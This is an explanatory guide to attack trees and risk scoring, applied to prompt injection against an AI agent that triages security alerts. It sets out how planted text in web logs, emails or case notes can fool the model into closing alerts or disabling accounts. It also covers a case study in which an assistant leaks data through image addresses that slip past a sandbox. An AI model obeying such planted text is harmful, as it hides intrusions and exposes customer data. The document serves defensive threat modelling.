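### OR, AND and ordered AND

An attacker needs to achieve only one child of an OR node, but every child of an AND node. For example, overhearing the safe's combination is an AND node because the thief has to listen to the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible, then works upwards, using these rules to decide whether each node is possible.

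Some steps also have to happen in a particular order. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an attacker who wants full control of a file server. The attacker could first upload a list of trusted machines, then use that trust to run commands, and finally exploit a flaw to gain administrator rights. These steps need an ordered AND, because each depends on the one before. The attacker could instead exploit flaws in two parts of the login software, which needs only an ordinary AND because either flaw can be exploited first.

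Nagaraja and Bahsi use an ordered AND in every attack path, with the preconditions before the attack itself. In their simplest example, an attacker who wants patients' records must gain control of what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before they can inject a prompt.

Shostack recommends using only OR nodes, which keeps a tree easy to read. The tree for the alert-handling agent also needs AND nodes, because planted text does harm only if the model acts on it. A tree that mixes node types needs clear labels. Shostack shows an outline of an attack on voting machines that lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" with no label to show whether the attacker needs one or both.

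### A tree as a set of attacks

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave these diagrams an exact meaning. A tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves. Three rules produce the set:

- A leaf stands for one attack, which contains only that leaf.
- OR(X, Y) stands for all the attacks in X together with all the attacks in Y.
- AND(X, Y) stands for every combination of one attack from X with one attack from Y.

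One example is a diner who wants a free lunch. The diner has to order a meal and leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running out. The AND node combines "order" with each way of leaving, which gives two attacks, {order, window} and {order, run}. If no leaf appears in more than one place, the number of attacks at an OR node is the sum of its children's counts, and the number at an AND node is their product.

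Two analysts may group the same steps differently and draw trees that look unalike. Mauw and Oostdijk treat trees as equivalent if they produce the same set of attacks, so the analysts can check whether their trees match by comparing the attacks each tree produces.

Each collection can contain the same leaf more than once. This could matter for the company, because one intrusion may raise two alerts, and the outsider would then have to deceive the agent twice. But the collections don't record order. A diner who ran out before ordering would get no lunch, but the collection would be the same. Jhawar and colleagues solve this by representing each attack as a graph that shows which steps must come before others. The alternatives multiply in the same way when the steps are ordered. *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018) gives a rule that "X, then Y or Z" is equivalent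 to "X then Y, or X then Z".

An attack path is slightly narrower than an attack as Mauw and Oostdijk define it, because it must be a minimal set of leaves that brings about the root. If {a} is enough, {a, b} is not an attack path, although their rules could produce both.

### The tree for the alert-handling agent

A complete tree for the company's root would start with an OR node, with planted text as one child beside others such as a hijacked analyst's account or an unprompted mistake by the model. The planted-text branch needs A, B and C, in that order:

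- A. Text written by the attacker reaches the model (OR)
  - A1. In a web log field
  - A2. In a reported email
  - A3. In a stored case note
- B. The model judges the alert harmless (OR)
  - B1. Because the text claims false authority
  - B2. Because the text imitates trusted structure, such as the end of a log entry followed by a verdict
  - B3. Because the text tells a plausible cover story
- C. The closure takes effect without a proper review (OR)
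  - C1. Company policy lets the agent close the alert by itself
  - C2. An analyst has to approve the closure and accepts the agent's summary without opening the evidence

The leaves under A come from the data flow diagram, which shows three places where the agent reads text that an outsider may have written. The leaves under B come from the experiments on planted text. C comes from the authority table, which lets the agent close only low-severity alerts by itself.

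Van hamme and colleagues build their trees in similar stages. They break the harm down into objectives and find techniques for each one. Then they look for concrete routes through the system, such as an injection in a support email, and place each route under a technique. The company instead keeps routes and deceptions separate, so it doesn't have to draw the same three routes under each of the three deceptions.

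The OR nodes look alike, but the outsider controls only some of the choices. The outsider chooses where to plant the text and what it claims. The alert's severity determines whether C1 or C2 applies, and the outsider can influence the severity only indirectly, for example by working slowly. An outsider who can't predict the severity would need text that works in both situations. Horne, Mauw and Tiu study trees in which the environment or a defender makes some of the choices in *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*.

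### When to stop

Schneier says to keep adding attacks "until you are done", and then suggests giving the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. This leaves open how detailed a leaf should be. For a security agent, a practical rule is to stop breaking a leaf down once someone can test or score it.

"The model is fooled" would be too broad, because different deceptions have very different success rates. But unless tests showed a difference, the company would gain little from splitting B1 into claims to be an analyst and claims to be the head of security, or from splitting A1 by log field. Pandey and Bhujang planted each text in a randomly chosen field and reported results by class of text, so their figures don't show whether the field matters.

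Their results do suggest splitting B2. Without defences, imitated structure succeeded on 17% of labels and 96% of summaries. A path through C1 depends on the model's verdict, which resembles a label, while a path through C2 depends on the summary the analyst reads. A single score for B2 would be wrong for at least one of them. The company can fix this by giving C1 and C2 their own copies of B, one about verdicts and one about summaries. This doubles the leaves under B to six but doesn't change the number of paths. The simpler tree is good enough for listing paths, but the company should make this change before scoring them.

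A3 could also be broken down further. Planted text can be in a case note only if the agent copied it from an earlier web log or email. Drawing both origins would give A four alternatives instead of three. The agent could also copy text from one note into the next indefinitely, but Mauw and Oostdijk don't allow loops in a tree, so an analyst would have to draw each earlier case as a separate step. The company stops at A3 because a tester can put text directly into a note and see whether the agent treats it as true. A separate test would have to measure how often outsiders' text gets into the notes.

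### The 18 paths

A and B each have three alternatives and C has two, so the tree contains 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths. The table lists them all.

| Example of the planted text | The agent closes the alert alone | An analyst approves |
|---|---|---|
| A browser name claims to speak for the security team | A1, B1, C1 | A1, B1, C2 |
| A requested page address imitates the end of a log entry and adds a verdict | A1, B2, C1 | A1, B2, C2 |
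| A browser name presents the requests as a planned test | A1, B3, C1 | A1, B3, C2 |
| An email claims to come from the head of security | A2, B1, C1 | A2, B1, C2 |
| An email imitates the result of the mail server's checks | A2, B2, C1 | A2, B2, C2 |
| An email explains its odd link as part of a software change | A2, B3, C1 | A2, B3, C2 |
| A case note repeats a stranger's claim to be an analyst | A3, B1, C1 | A3, B1, C2 |
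| A case note contains a fake verdict in the agent's own format | A3, B2, C1 | A3, B2, C2 |
| A case note records the intruder's address as a testing firm's | A3, B3, C1 | A3, B3, C2 |

Case one is the path A1, B3, C1. The abuse case described this path in detail but did not cover the other 17. Pandey and Bhujang's experiments cover the deceptions in the first two rows. They planted nothing in emails or case notes, so the company can't assume that their success rates apply to the rows for emails and case notes.

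### What two of the paths require

Each path is only a short list of leaves, and much else has to be true before it can work. For A1, B3, C1, the prerequisites are:

1. The outsider can reach the website and has found the flaw that exposes customer records.
2. The web server records the browser name, and the SIEM stores enough of it for the story to make sense.
3. The SIEM raises an alert about the requests and rates it low severity.
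4. The agent retrieves at least one log entry that contains the story.
5. The story fits the activity, and nothing forces the agent to check it against the security team's list of planned tests.
6. Company policy lets the agent close low-severity alerts alone.
7. No analyst reopens the alert within 24 hours, for example after investigating another alert about the same intrusion.

The outsider needs no extra access to plant the text. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the same request can carry out the attack and contain the text meant to hide it.

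The path A3, B2, C2 takes longer to prepare:

1. In an earlier case, the agent read the outsider's text and copied it into a note.
2. The copied text still looks like one of the agent's own verdicts, even if the agent shortened or reworded it.
3. Nobody has corrected or deleted the note.
4. The SIEM raises an alert about the new intrusion and rates it above low severity.
5. The agent finds the old note, perhaps because the same address appears in both cases.
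6. The agent accepts the fake verdict as its own finding and writes a summary that calls the alert harmless.
7. The analyst approves the closure after reading only the summary.
8. No analyst reopens the alert within 24 hours.

An outsider normally can't see the company's case notes, so they would have to start the intrusion without knowing whether the first three conditions hold. Someone with access to the notes, such as a malicious analyst, could check first.

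### Pruning the tree

Multiplying the alternatives counts every combination, including some that can't happen. Suppose the SIEM rates every alert about a reported email as low severity, and the agent reads reported emails only when it handles those alerts. An analyst would then never have to approve a closure that depended on a reported email. That rules out the three paths that contain both A2 and C2, which leaves 15.

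Schneier's possible and impossible labels wouldn't reveal this. A2 is possible and C2 is possible, so an AND node above them would count as possible too. Deleting either leaf would be wrong as well, because each belongs to other paths that still work. The company can cross out the three combinations in its list or redraw the tree with two branches:

- A1 or A3, then any of B1 to B3, then C1 or C2: 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths
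- A2, then any of B1 to B3, then C1: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 paths

Van hamme and colleagues likewise include only combinations that the system's architecture allows. Shostack advises marking infeasible nodes instead of deleting them, so later readers can see that someone considered them. He also suggests testing whether they are impossible. Here, a tester could check the SIEM's rating rules and try to get the agent to open a reported email during a more serious case.

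A low success rate is not a good enough reason to prune a path. Plain commands never changed a label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, but zero successes in 120 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%, and the same commands did affect some summaries. If the company added plain commands as B4, an unpruned tree would have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths. The low success rate would affect the new paths' scores, but the paths would stay in the tree.

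Filtering an attack tree node by node can also give wrong results. In an example from Mauw and Oostdijk, an attack has three steps that cost 5 each, and two of them sit under a shared node. An analyst wants to see every attack except those that cost exactly 10. The filter would delete the shared node because it costs 10, even though the whole attack costs 15 and should stay. Mauw and Oostdijk show that this method is safe under certain conditions. For example, it can select attacks that need no special equipment, because no step in such an attack needs any.

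### Removing C1

Suppose the company requires an analyst to approve every closure, which removes C1. This leaves 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 paths in the original tree, all through C2. Removing one leaf under A or B instead would have left 12, because each of those nodes has three alternatives, while C has two.

Under the new policy, the pruned tree has nine feasible paths. The policy rules out the nine of its 15 paths that contain C1, which leaves six. But it also sends alerts about reported emails to an analyst, which makes the combination of A2 and C2 feasible again and restores three paths. The company could easily have missed these three if it had deleted them instead of marking them.

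Halving the number of paths may not halve the risk. Analysts who previously approved only serious cases would also have to approve every routine closure, and Schneider warns that people who face too many approvals may start agreeing to everything. That would make C2 more likely and could cancel part of the benefit.

### A second root

The company also wants to know how an outsider could get an innocent employee's account disabled, as in case two. Schneier gives each goal its own tree but allows trees to share nodes. The second tree might look like this:

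- The outsider prepares the evidence (AND, in any order)
  - D. The outsider stages events, such as failed sign-ins
  - A. The outsider's text reaches the model through A1, A2 or A3
- E. The model then judges that someone has taken over the account, because of false authority (E1), imitated structure (E2) or a plausible story (E3)
- F. The agent then disables the account, either because policy lets it act alone (F1) or because an analyst approves without opening the evidence (F2)

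This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths again. If failed sign-ins can convince the agent without planted text, the tree needs another branch, which adds two paths, one through F1 and one through F2.

The two trees share A1, A2 and A3. If the SIEM started cutting browser names to 20 characters, A1 would become harder to use in both, and the company would need to test the change only once. E1 to E3 use the same kinds of deception as B1 to B3, but they lead the model to the opposite conclusion. A model that is easily tricked into classifying an attack as harmless may be much harder to trick into classifying an innocent account as dangerous, so the company has to test the two sets of leaves separately.

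F2 resembles C2, since both depend on an analyst trusting a summary. However, the agent needs approval only for administrator accounts, and analysts may check those more carefully than a routine closure. C1 doesn't appear in the second tree, so requiring approval for every closure would not protect the clerk in case two, whose ordinary account the agent could still disable without approval.

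## How are prerequisites, likelihood and impact scored?

The tree for the alert-handling agent has 18 paths, or 15 after pruning, and the company can't block them all at once. To decide what to fix first, analysts rate impact (how much harm the root would cause) and likelihood (how easily an attacker could reach it). They rate impact at the root, because stolen customer records do the same damage no matter which deception closed the alert. They rate likelihood at the leaves, where they can judge or test a single step, and then combine those ratings up the tree.

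### Impact

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. It has five levels of impact, from very low to very high. At the moderate level, an organisation can still perform its main functions, but much less effectively. At the high level, it may be unable to perform one of them, or may suffer a major financial loss.

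Van hamme and colleagues based MATRA on this guide but use only three levels, which depend partly on recovery:

- Low: the harm is limited and the organisation recovers quickly.
- Moderate: the losses are noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- High: the disruption, financial loss or damage to reputation is major, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible.

The people responsible for the system give each asset three ratings, one each for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings can differ by threat source, such as a competitor or an accident. Each harmful outcome then gets the highest rating given for any source.

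In case one, the company can't get the stolen records back from a criminal, so it rates the impact high. The impact in case three is probably low or moderate, because the 140 employees get their laptops back the same morning. In case two, the impact depends mostly on the size of the false invoice.

A single rating at the root can hide differences between paths. In the agent's tree, paths through C1 involve low-severity alerts, while those through C2 involve more serious alerts, which may reflect worse intrusions. The company could split the root in two, but for now it uses the higher rating for both sets of paths.

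### From prerequisites to likelihood

NIST separates the likelihood that an event will start from the likelihood that it will cause harm once it has. The likelihood that an attack will start depends on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. For accidents, an organisation can estimate this likelihood from its own records. NIST rates it as moderate if an error happens between 1 and 10 times a year, and high if it happens between 10 and 100 times. The company could rate the trigger for case three by counting how often its IT team installs unfamiliar software.

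Some prerequisites concern the attacker, such as a stolen password or the skill to find a flaw in the website. Others concern the organisation. NIST calls these predisposing conditions and gives the example of a computer with no network connection, which is harder to attack remotely. For the alert-handling agent, these conditions include a SIEM that stores the whole browser name and a policy that lets the agent close alerts on its own.

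Before scoring anything, Van hamme and colleagues drop any threat source that has no credible motive or no way to reach the system. Skill is a matter of degree, so they compare it with what each attack requires. The company should therefore score its tree separately for each actor. For example, a malicious analyst, unlike an outsider, can write a case note directly.

Each prerequisite should also count only once. If the company lowers a leaf's score because the attack needs a stolen password, it shouldn't add "steal a password" to the tree as another step.

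NIST doesn't require a specific rule for combining the two judgements. An organisation may take the higher, the lower or a weighted average, as long as it states its rule. The sample table in NIST's guide can rate the overall likelihood too high. For example, it gives a moderate rating to an attack that is very likely to start but unlikely to cause harm. The chance that an attack both starts and causes harm can't be higher than the chance that it causes harm once started.

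A footnote defines these likelihoods as scores based on evidence and judgement, not as likelihoods in the strict statistical sense. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, written by supporters of a rival method, calls such footnotes a cop-out that can't excuse violating basic logic. The criticism is fair if anyone reads the scores as probabilities, but the scores can still be useful for ranking risks if everyone uses the same table.

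### How MATRA combines the ratings

MATRA starts with capability fit, which compares an attacker's capability with the skill an attack requires.

| Attacker's capability | Attack needs low skill | Moderate skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High fit | Moderate fit | Low fit |
| Moderate | High fit | High fit | Moderate fit |
| High | High fit | High fit | High fit |

The analyst then estimates residual success, which is how likely the attack is to work despite the existing controls. If no control applies, residual success is high. A second table combines residual success with capability fit to give the likelihood of that route.

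| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

If an attack is easy for the attacker, the table rates its likelihood as moderate even when an effective control is in place. This is cautious, but it means the attack gets the same rating whether the control stops 85% of attempts or 99.9%, if the analyst rates residual success as low in both cases.

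Accidents have no attacker, so Van hamme and colleagues replace capability fit with the event's inherent likelihood, which the result can't exceed. A model error with a moderate inherent likelihood stays moderate even if no control would catch it, whereas under the table above it would be high.

The next step is to combine the routes. An attack usually has several objectives that must all succeed, with several possible routes to each. MATRA takes the highest likelihood among the routes to each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest. It then takes the lowest of these results across the objectives, because failing at any one of them stops the attack:

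likelihood = the lowest, across objectives, of (the highest among that objective's routes)

Finally, the analyst multiplies the likelihood level by the impact level to get a score, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, very low risk | 2, low | 3, moderate |
| Moderate | 2, low | 4, moderate | 6, high |
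| High | 3, moderate | 6, high | 9, very high |

A risk of 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a risk of 3, because nothing shows that "moderate" is exactly twice "low". The risk labels also depend on the method. For a moderate likelihood and a high impact, MATRA gives a high risk, while NIST's sample table gives a moderate one. A manager comparing reports from two consultants would need to know which table each used.

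### The OpenClaw case study

Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember earlier work. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking service alone. The developer gives the assistant instructions through Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. The assistant can also read and change the live customer database.

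The analysis identified seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of which were rated high impact. The threat sources were a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider and an accident.

In the main example, a malicious customer tries to get other customers' personal details by sending a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The customer has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. Both objectives were rated high under the default settings, which gave the maximum risk of 9.

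Isolating the assistant's commands in a sandbox left the risk at 9. The sandbox cut those commands off from the network, but the messaging tool runs outside it, so the assistant could still email the data to the attacker. The assistant could also put the data into the web address of an image in a Telegram message. Telegram would fetch the image automatically, sending the data to whoever ran the server at that address.

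Two controls on the assistant's output cut the risk score to 3. One allowed emails only to approved recipients, and the other removed or rewrote suspicious web addresses. The chance of manipulating the model stayed high, because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job, but the attacker no longer had an easy way to get the data out.

The drop to 3 depends on the skill ratings. If the malicious customer has a high capability fit for any of the routes for getting data out, MATRA's table leaves that route at moderate, and the risk falls only to 6. A score of 3 therefore assumes that every route needs at least moderate skill, although Van hamme and colleagues say the attack takes little more than a convincing message.

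In another example, the model mistakenly writes a database command that cancels paid bookings along with unpaid ones. The error was moderately likely and its impact was high, so the risk score was 6. Giving the assistant a read-only database role cut the score to 3, because the faulty command could no longer change anything.

Making the assistant read-only would also stop it from cancelling unpaid bookings, which the developer had asked it to do, and the score doesn't account for that loss. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change. The assistant could then still cancel bookings, but this control would depend on that person spotting the mistake.

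The impact rating is also debatable. The table of business impacts rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the final score uses the high rating given to deliberate damage. With the moderate rating, the risk would have been 4 before the control and 2 afterwards.

In a third example, instructions on a web page make the assistant run a query so large that it overloads the database. Limits on the time, cost and number of queries cut the risk score from 9 to 3. The sandbox wouldn't help here or in the bookings example, since the assistant needs to reach the database to do its work.

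All these scores are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues didn't run the attacks to check whether they became less successful. They chose coarse scales to limit the effect of subjective ratings, and they suggest using test results to improve them. The case study is most useful for showing why a control may not lower a risk. The sandbox blocked one way out but left others open, and a team that only asked whether the sandbox worked might have missed them.

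### What the highest and lowest scores leave out

MATRA's rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how many steps an attack needs. An attack with three moderate steps is rated moderate, the same as an attack with one. If each moderate step had an independent 50% chance of success, the three-step attack would succeed only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), compared with 50% for the one-step attack.

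The rule also ignores how many alternative routes an attacker has, so one moderate route scores the same as six. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance of success and the attacker could try them all, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶).

Taking the lowest score across required steps tends to overstate the likelihood, while taking the highest among alternatives tends to understate it. These errors may partly cancel, but not necessarily. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore recommend also looking at all feasible routes together, but the scores in their case study follow the easiest route.

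The rule can hide improvements too. If an attack has one high step and two moderate ones, reducing the high step to moderate doesn't change the score. A team that judged its work only by the score might conclude that the improvement was worthless.

The highest score is still the right one to use if the attacker has one attempt and knows the best route. It also helps a team decide what to fix first. The score is misleading if someone treats it as the chance that the attack will succeed.

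### Scoring the agent's tree

The company can now score the outsider in case one, who has moderate skill. The example uses the copy of B about verdicts, rather than the other copy, because here the agent closes the alert alone.

| Step | Reasoning | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A. The text reaches the model | Anyone can change a browser name, and no control keeps it out of the log | High |
| B. The model judges the alert harmless | Writing the text takes little skill, so the fit is high; in tests with a simple defence, two kinds of text worked less than 20% of the time, so residual success is low | Moderate |
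| C. The closure takes effect without a proper review | The outsider doesn't act here, so the company uses an inherent likelihood; the SIEM must rate the alert as low severity, and nobody must look at it within 24 hours | Moderate |

The lowest of these is moderate. With a high impact, the risk is 6.

If analysts start reviewing each day's automatic closures and reopen most of the mistaken ones, C becomes low and the risk falls to 3. But if the SIEM instead shortened browser names enough to bring A down to moderate, the risk would stay at 6.

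The ratings depend on where the company sets the boundaries between categories. MATRA doesn't define low as a percentage, so the company chose 20%. NIST warns that assigning a borderline risk to one category or another can have a large effect on priorities. Here, rating residual success as moderate would raise B to high but leave the risk at 6, because C would still be moderate. Moving C between low and moderate would change the result. Recording the reason for each rating, as in the table above, lets someone else find and challenge the ratings that affect the result.

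### Using probabilities

Probabilities can take account of the number of steps and alternatives. For steps that must all succeed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. For alternatives, the calculation depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can choose only one, the analyst takes the highest probability. If the attacker can try them all and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

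1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give the example of a thief who wants a PIN. The thief can steal a notebook, with a 7% chance of success, or attack the encryption, which takes two steps with 95% and 1% chances of success. The second route has a 95% × 1% = 0.95% chance, so stealing the notebook is most likely to succeed. The same method can find the fastest attack by adding the times of required steps and picking the shortest alternative.

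For the agent's tree, the company uses these numbers:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A. The text reaches the model | 0.9 | Invented |
| B1. False authority works | 0.15 | Measured by Pandey and Bhujang |
| B2. Imitated structure works | 0.17 | Measured by Pandey and Bhujang |
| B3. A cover story works | Left out | No comparable measurement |
| C. The closure takes effect without a proper review | 0.4 | Invented |

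The measured rates are for labels from gpt-4o-mini, an older model, with prompts that marked the log fields as untrusted data. Canale tested cover stories, but on other models and only with attacks that those models had caught without a cover story, so its rates don't apply here.

If B1 and B2 are independent and the outsider can use both, the probability of B is:

B = 1 − (0.85 × 0.83) ≈ 0.29

The probability of reaching the root is then:

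root = 0.9 × 0.29 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11

Multiplying A, B and C is valid if each number is estimated from cases where the earlier steps have succeeded. B1 and B2 meet this condition, because every malicious log entry in the experiment contained planted text. For C, the company would have to use the rate among alerts that the model had wrongly judged harmless, which could be quite different from the rate for all alerts.

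### If the deceptions overlap

B1 and B2 may not be independent. Some log entries may be ambiguous enough for either text to fool the model, while others show such an obvious attack that neither works. Pandey and Bhujang report how often each text worked, but not whether both worked on the same entries.

Even so, the company can calculate a range. If false authority works only on entries where imitated structure also works, it adds nothing, and B is 0.17. If the two never work on the same entry, B is 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32. The root therefore lies between:

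- 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.4 ≈ 0.06
- 0.9 × 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 0.12

The lower figure is also the probability of the likeliest single attack, which uses only imitated structure.

This range covers every possible overlap between the two deceptions, but it assumes that using one doesn't change how well the other works. If the outsider put both texts in the same log entry, the model might be more likely to treat them as suspicious, as Gemini 4 was when Canale planted commands in every field the attacker could write. The true figure could then fall outside the range.

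### Steps that appear more than once

Multiplying up the tree can also give the wrong result when the same step appears in more than one place. Suppose the outsider wants the intrusion alert closed and the clerk's account disabled, and one planted text makes both false claims. The company has a tree for each goal, and step A appears in both. Multiplying the two trees' results would count A twice, as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But the text has to reach the model only once, so A should count once, as 0.9.

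Budde and Stoelinga solve this problem with a binary decision diagram, which represents the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about its steps. The diagram can become extremely large, and they prove that finding a minimal attack is computationally hard in general. The company's trees are small enough to check by hand. Budde and Stoelinga left open the problem of finding an efficient general method for large trees that contain both shared steps and steps in a fixed order.

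MATRA's simpler rule avoids this mistake. Counting a step twice doesn't change the lowest score across required steps or the highest among alternatives.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The estimate of 0.11 is rough even if the company accepts the independence assumption. Pandey and Bhujang's rates for B1 and B2 have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If both rates were 7 points too high or too low, the root could be as low as about 0.06 or as high as about 0.15. The margin of error covers only chance variation in a test on artificial logs, so the company's agent could perform much better or worse.

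Leaving out B3 treats it as if it never works, which is almost certainly too optimistic. If a cover story had an independent 20% chance of success, the root would rise to 0.16. At 50%, it would rise to 0.23. The company should mark B3 as unknown and show several possible values, so nobody mistakes a missing measurement for a safe result.

The example also leaves out alerts that need an analyst's approval. For these, the company should use the rates for summaries, which were 44% for false authority and 75% for imitated structure with the same defence. If these are independent, B is 0.86. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the SIEM rates the alert above low severity, an analyst approves the closure without opening the evidence, and nobody looks at the alert again within 24 hours. This route adds 0.9 × 0.86 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08. The company can add this to the 0.11 for low-severity alerts because one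 alert can't be in both groups. The total is about 0.18 if the two parts are added before rounding.

The invented values affect the estimate at least as much as the measured ones. Lowering C from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the original estimate from 0.11 to 0.05, and raising C to 0.8 would increase it to 0.21. However, the probabilities reflect improvements that MATRA's score did not capture. Reducing A from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, would cut the original estimate to 0.06.

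These figures assume that someone tries an attack, so they don't give the chance of a successful attack in the next year. They also leave out the chance that the outsider will find the flaw that exposes the customer records. An outsider who can try repeatedly may succeed more often than the figures suggest. To estimate the yearly risk, the company would need to know how often such people target it, but it has no reliable record of attacks that its own agent may have closed.

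## How do the results guide controls and tests?

A path's score helps the company decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show which step on the path to fix. Many paths share steps, so a control on a shared step can hinder several paths at once. The company also has to test each control, and retest it when the agent changes.

### Attaching controls to steps

An ordinary attack tree contains only the attacker's steps. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) added the defender's steps. In an attack–defence tree, an analyst can attach a control to any attack step and an attack to any control.

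Passwords are one example. People used to choose names and dictionary words, so attackers tried whole dictionaries. Companies then required letters, digits and symbols, and people responded by writing their passwords on sticky notes or reusing one password for several accounts. The tree places each move below the one it responds to, so a reader can see why a control exists and what has since weakened it.

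Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, show how to calculate whether an attack still works. An attacker can reach a server as an insider, by stealing the machine, or from outside. An insider needs both a network connection and a password, and a firewall protects against the outside attack. With 1 for "works" and 0 for "doesn't work", a step with a control attached has the value "attack AND NOT control":

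- insider: 1 AND 1 = 1
- theft: 1
- outside attack: 1 AND NOT 1 = 0
- root: 1 OR 1 OR 0 = 1

The firewall works perfectly and the server is still open to attack.

In the agent's tree, the company could attach a control to C, the step in which a closure takes effect without a proper review. Before any alert closes, ordinary software would check that the agent has cited a supporting fact from a field that outsiders can't write to. The company should then add an attacker's likely workaround to the tree, such as sending hundreds of requests that fail so that genuine response codes appear to support the false verdict.

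### Controls on shared steps

The table compares four possible controls by the number of paths they affect. It uses the pruned tree for closed alerts, which has 15 paths, and the tree for disabled accounts, which has 18.

| Control | Attached to | Paths to a closed alert | Paths to a disabled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the text that visitors can put in the web log | A1 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 18 |
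| Filter out false claims of authority | B1 and E1 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 18 |
| Review each day's automatic closures | C1 | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| Check the evidence before any closure | C | 15 of 15 | 0 |

Every path to a closed alert passes through C, so the evidence check affects them all. The filter affects only a third of the paths, and an outsider whose claim of authority fails can switch to a cover story. However, the evidence check does not help in case two, which involves the clerk, while a control on A1 helps in both trees.

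A control can affect a path without blocking it, so the company also needs to consider how well each control works. A mediocre control on a shared step can reduce the risk slightly more than a perfect control on a single leaf. In the earlier estimate, the chance of reaching the root through an automatic closure was about 0.11. A perfect filter for false authority, which is a single leaf, would reduce it to 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.4 ≈ 0.06. A review that halved C, which is a shared step, would reduce it to about 0.05.

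### A healthcare assistant scored with CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi used attack–defence trees to compare whole sets of controls. Their example was a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records, and calls outside services such as translators. They drew one tree for each of three harmful goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to the records. They split each path into prerequisites and execution.

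They scored the leaves with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws out of 10. One part of the score, exploitability, measures how easy a flaw is to use:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The attack vector is how close the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact. Complexity is low or high. The other two factors are what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether someone else has to act, such as by clicking a link. CVSS assigns a fixed number to each rating, and the four ratings that make an attack easiest together give a score of 3.89.

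Early in a project there is no finished system to examine, so Nagaraja and Bahsi matched each leaf with a similar flaw from public records and borrowed its rating. For prompt injection, an attacker could meet the prerequisite in five ways:

| Way of getting text to the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 |
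| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 |

An attacker needs only one of these, so the prerequisites score 3.89, the highest of the five. Execution, meaning the injection itself, also scores 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two, so it is 3.89 as well. Adding 3.60 for the impact on medical procedures and rounding up gives 7.5, which is in the high range of CVSS.

### Prerequisites first or guardrails first

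A control in this method changes one or more of the four factors. For example, stronger sign-in checks raise the privileges an attacker needs to take over an account. Nagaraja and Bahsi gave each control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users. They then compared four sets of controls for prompt injection.

| Controls added | Prerequisites | Execution | Path | CVSS score | Cost levels |
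|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one prerequisite | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all prerequisites | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All prerequisites plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening one prerequisite meant tying each user's session to a known device. This made it harder to take over a user's computer, but the attacker could still take over an account. Hardening all the prerequisites meant adding measures such as stronger sign-in and narrower access keys. The guardrails rewrote incoming text in a standard form, marked it as separate from instructions, and restricted attempts to override those instructions.

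Hardening every prerequisite gave the lowest score, and guardrails alone came fairly close with some cheaper controls. Adding human approval didn't lower the path's score any further, because the prerequisites were already at 1.62 and a path can't score higher than its harder stage. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can help a team avoid paying twice for the same reduction. But scoring a path by its lowest-scoring stage, as MATRA also does, doesn't account for how many obstacles an attacker faces.

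For attacks on the component that assigns the assistant's tasks, hardening the main prerequisites reduced exploitability from 3.89 to 2.84, and hardening all of them reduced it to 1.62. Guardrails on execution, such as a list of permitted tasks, also reduced it to 1.62 by themselves, and combining the two reduced it no further. Whether to start with prerequisites or guardrails therefore depends on the attack path.

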